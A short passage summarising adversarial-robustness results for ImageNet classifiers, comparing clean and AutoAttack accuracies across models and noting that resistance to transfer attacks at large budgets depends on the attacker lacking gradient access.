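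Robust ImageNet classifiers still make many mistakes. The 11 models mentioned above had accuracies of 69.6% to 79.1% on clean images and 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack. A small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had the highest robust accuracy, and a Swin-B transformer came within half a percentage point of it. The group doesn't include the large ConvNeXt and Swin networks on the leaderboard.

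These figures apply only to a budget of 4, a quarter of the usual budget in transfer experiments. Robustness falls quickly at larger budgets. In Yang and colleagues' tests, seven-step PGD reduced the robust WideResNet-50's accuracy to 42.0% at a budget of 4 and 19.4% at a budget of 8. But perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 at a budget of 16 fooled the same network on at most 19.6% of images. The network's resistance to transfer attacks at large budgets therefore depends heavily on the attacker not having its gradients.
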